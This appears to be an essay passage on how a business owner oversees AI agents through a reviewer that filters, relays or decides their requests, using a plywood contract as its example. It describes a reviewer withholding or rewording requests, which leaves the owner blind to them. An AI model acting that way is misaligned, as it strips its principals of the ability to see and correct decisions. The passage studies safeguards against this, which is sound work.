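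A reviewer of AI agents could easily become the owner's only way of learning about their requests. Suppose the agents send 100 requests a year that she would want to see, and the reviewer withholds ten. With no other source, she misses all ten, but if a second route catches half of them, she misses five. The second route is useful only if it tends to miss different cases from the reviewer. On a ward it does, because the bedside nurse, unlike the remote nurse, can see the patient. For the owner, the second route could be a bookkeeper who reads new contracts, or purchasing software that holds any commitment longer than three months. A weekly list of everything the reviewer had decided for her would come too late to stop a purchase, but it would show her how the reviewer was using its authority.

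The owner could also let the agents contact her directly, though agents that can always bypass the reviewer would bring back the interruptions. A limit on direct questions might help. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents limited to one to three questions per task kept 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from unlimited questions. They kept 86% to 94% of the total score, but agents that asked nothing already scored fairly well. If the owner allowed each agent one direct question a day, she could also check which of those questions the reviewer would have withheld, and so learn what it was missing.

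### When to filter, relay or ask directly

If agents send dozens of requests a day and most are trivial, their owner will probably stop reading them. A reviewer who filters the requests may then do less harm through occasional mistakes than the owner would through inattention. Turan simulated this trade-off with a human reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the software sent this person every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. This pattern results largely from the assumption about fatigue, so the simulation is not evidence of how quickly real people tire. Filtering works best if mistakes are easy to reverse, the filtering reviewer has a good record of the owner's preferences, and important requests have another way to reach the owner.

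The plywood contract is a better case for relaying, because the request is rare, the decision is expensive to reverse, and the answer depends on plans that only the owner knows. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey, lists what a person needs at such a handover: the relevant evidence, the proposed action, what remains uncertain, and the authority to pause or reject the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds a clear statement of whether the action can be reversed and an option to modify it.

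The reviewer could tell the owner that switching would save $2,400, that leaving within a year would cost $6,000, and that her messages don't indicate whether she might need to leave. The owner could answer in a minute. She would still be relying on the summary to be accurate, so it should include the clause itself.

Direct contact makes more sense when the action is serious and irreversible, when a delay would be harmful, or when the request concerns the reviewer's own conduct. The Singapore Consensus describes safeguards in which an agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a human decision-maker structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. A reviewer who could withhold or reword the request would weaken that protection. Direct contact is also better if the reviewer knows nothing that the agent doesn't, since the review would add little except delay.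 However, the principal has to understand the question, and an owner who has never read a supply contract may be safer with a reviewer's explanation than with the agent's unedited request.

A company can combine all three. Fixed rules send the largest commitments straight to the owner, while a reviewer relays changes of terms to her and decides routine orders itself. In the plywood case, the owner says no to the long commitment. The reviewer checks that the agent has reordered from the old supplier and records that she does not want long commitments. The next time a cheap supplier asks for one, the reviewer could refuse without interrupting her, but by then she may have moved to the smaller workshop and welcome a fixed price.
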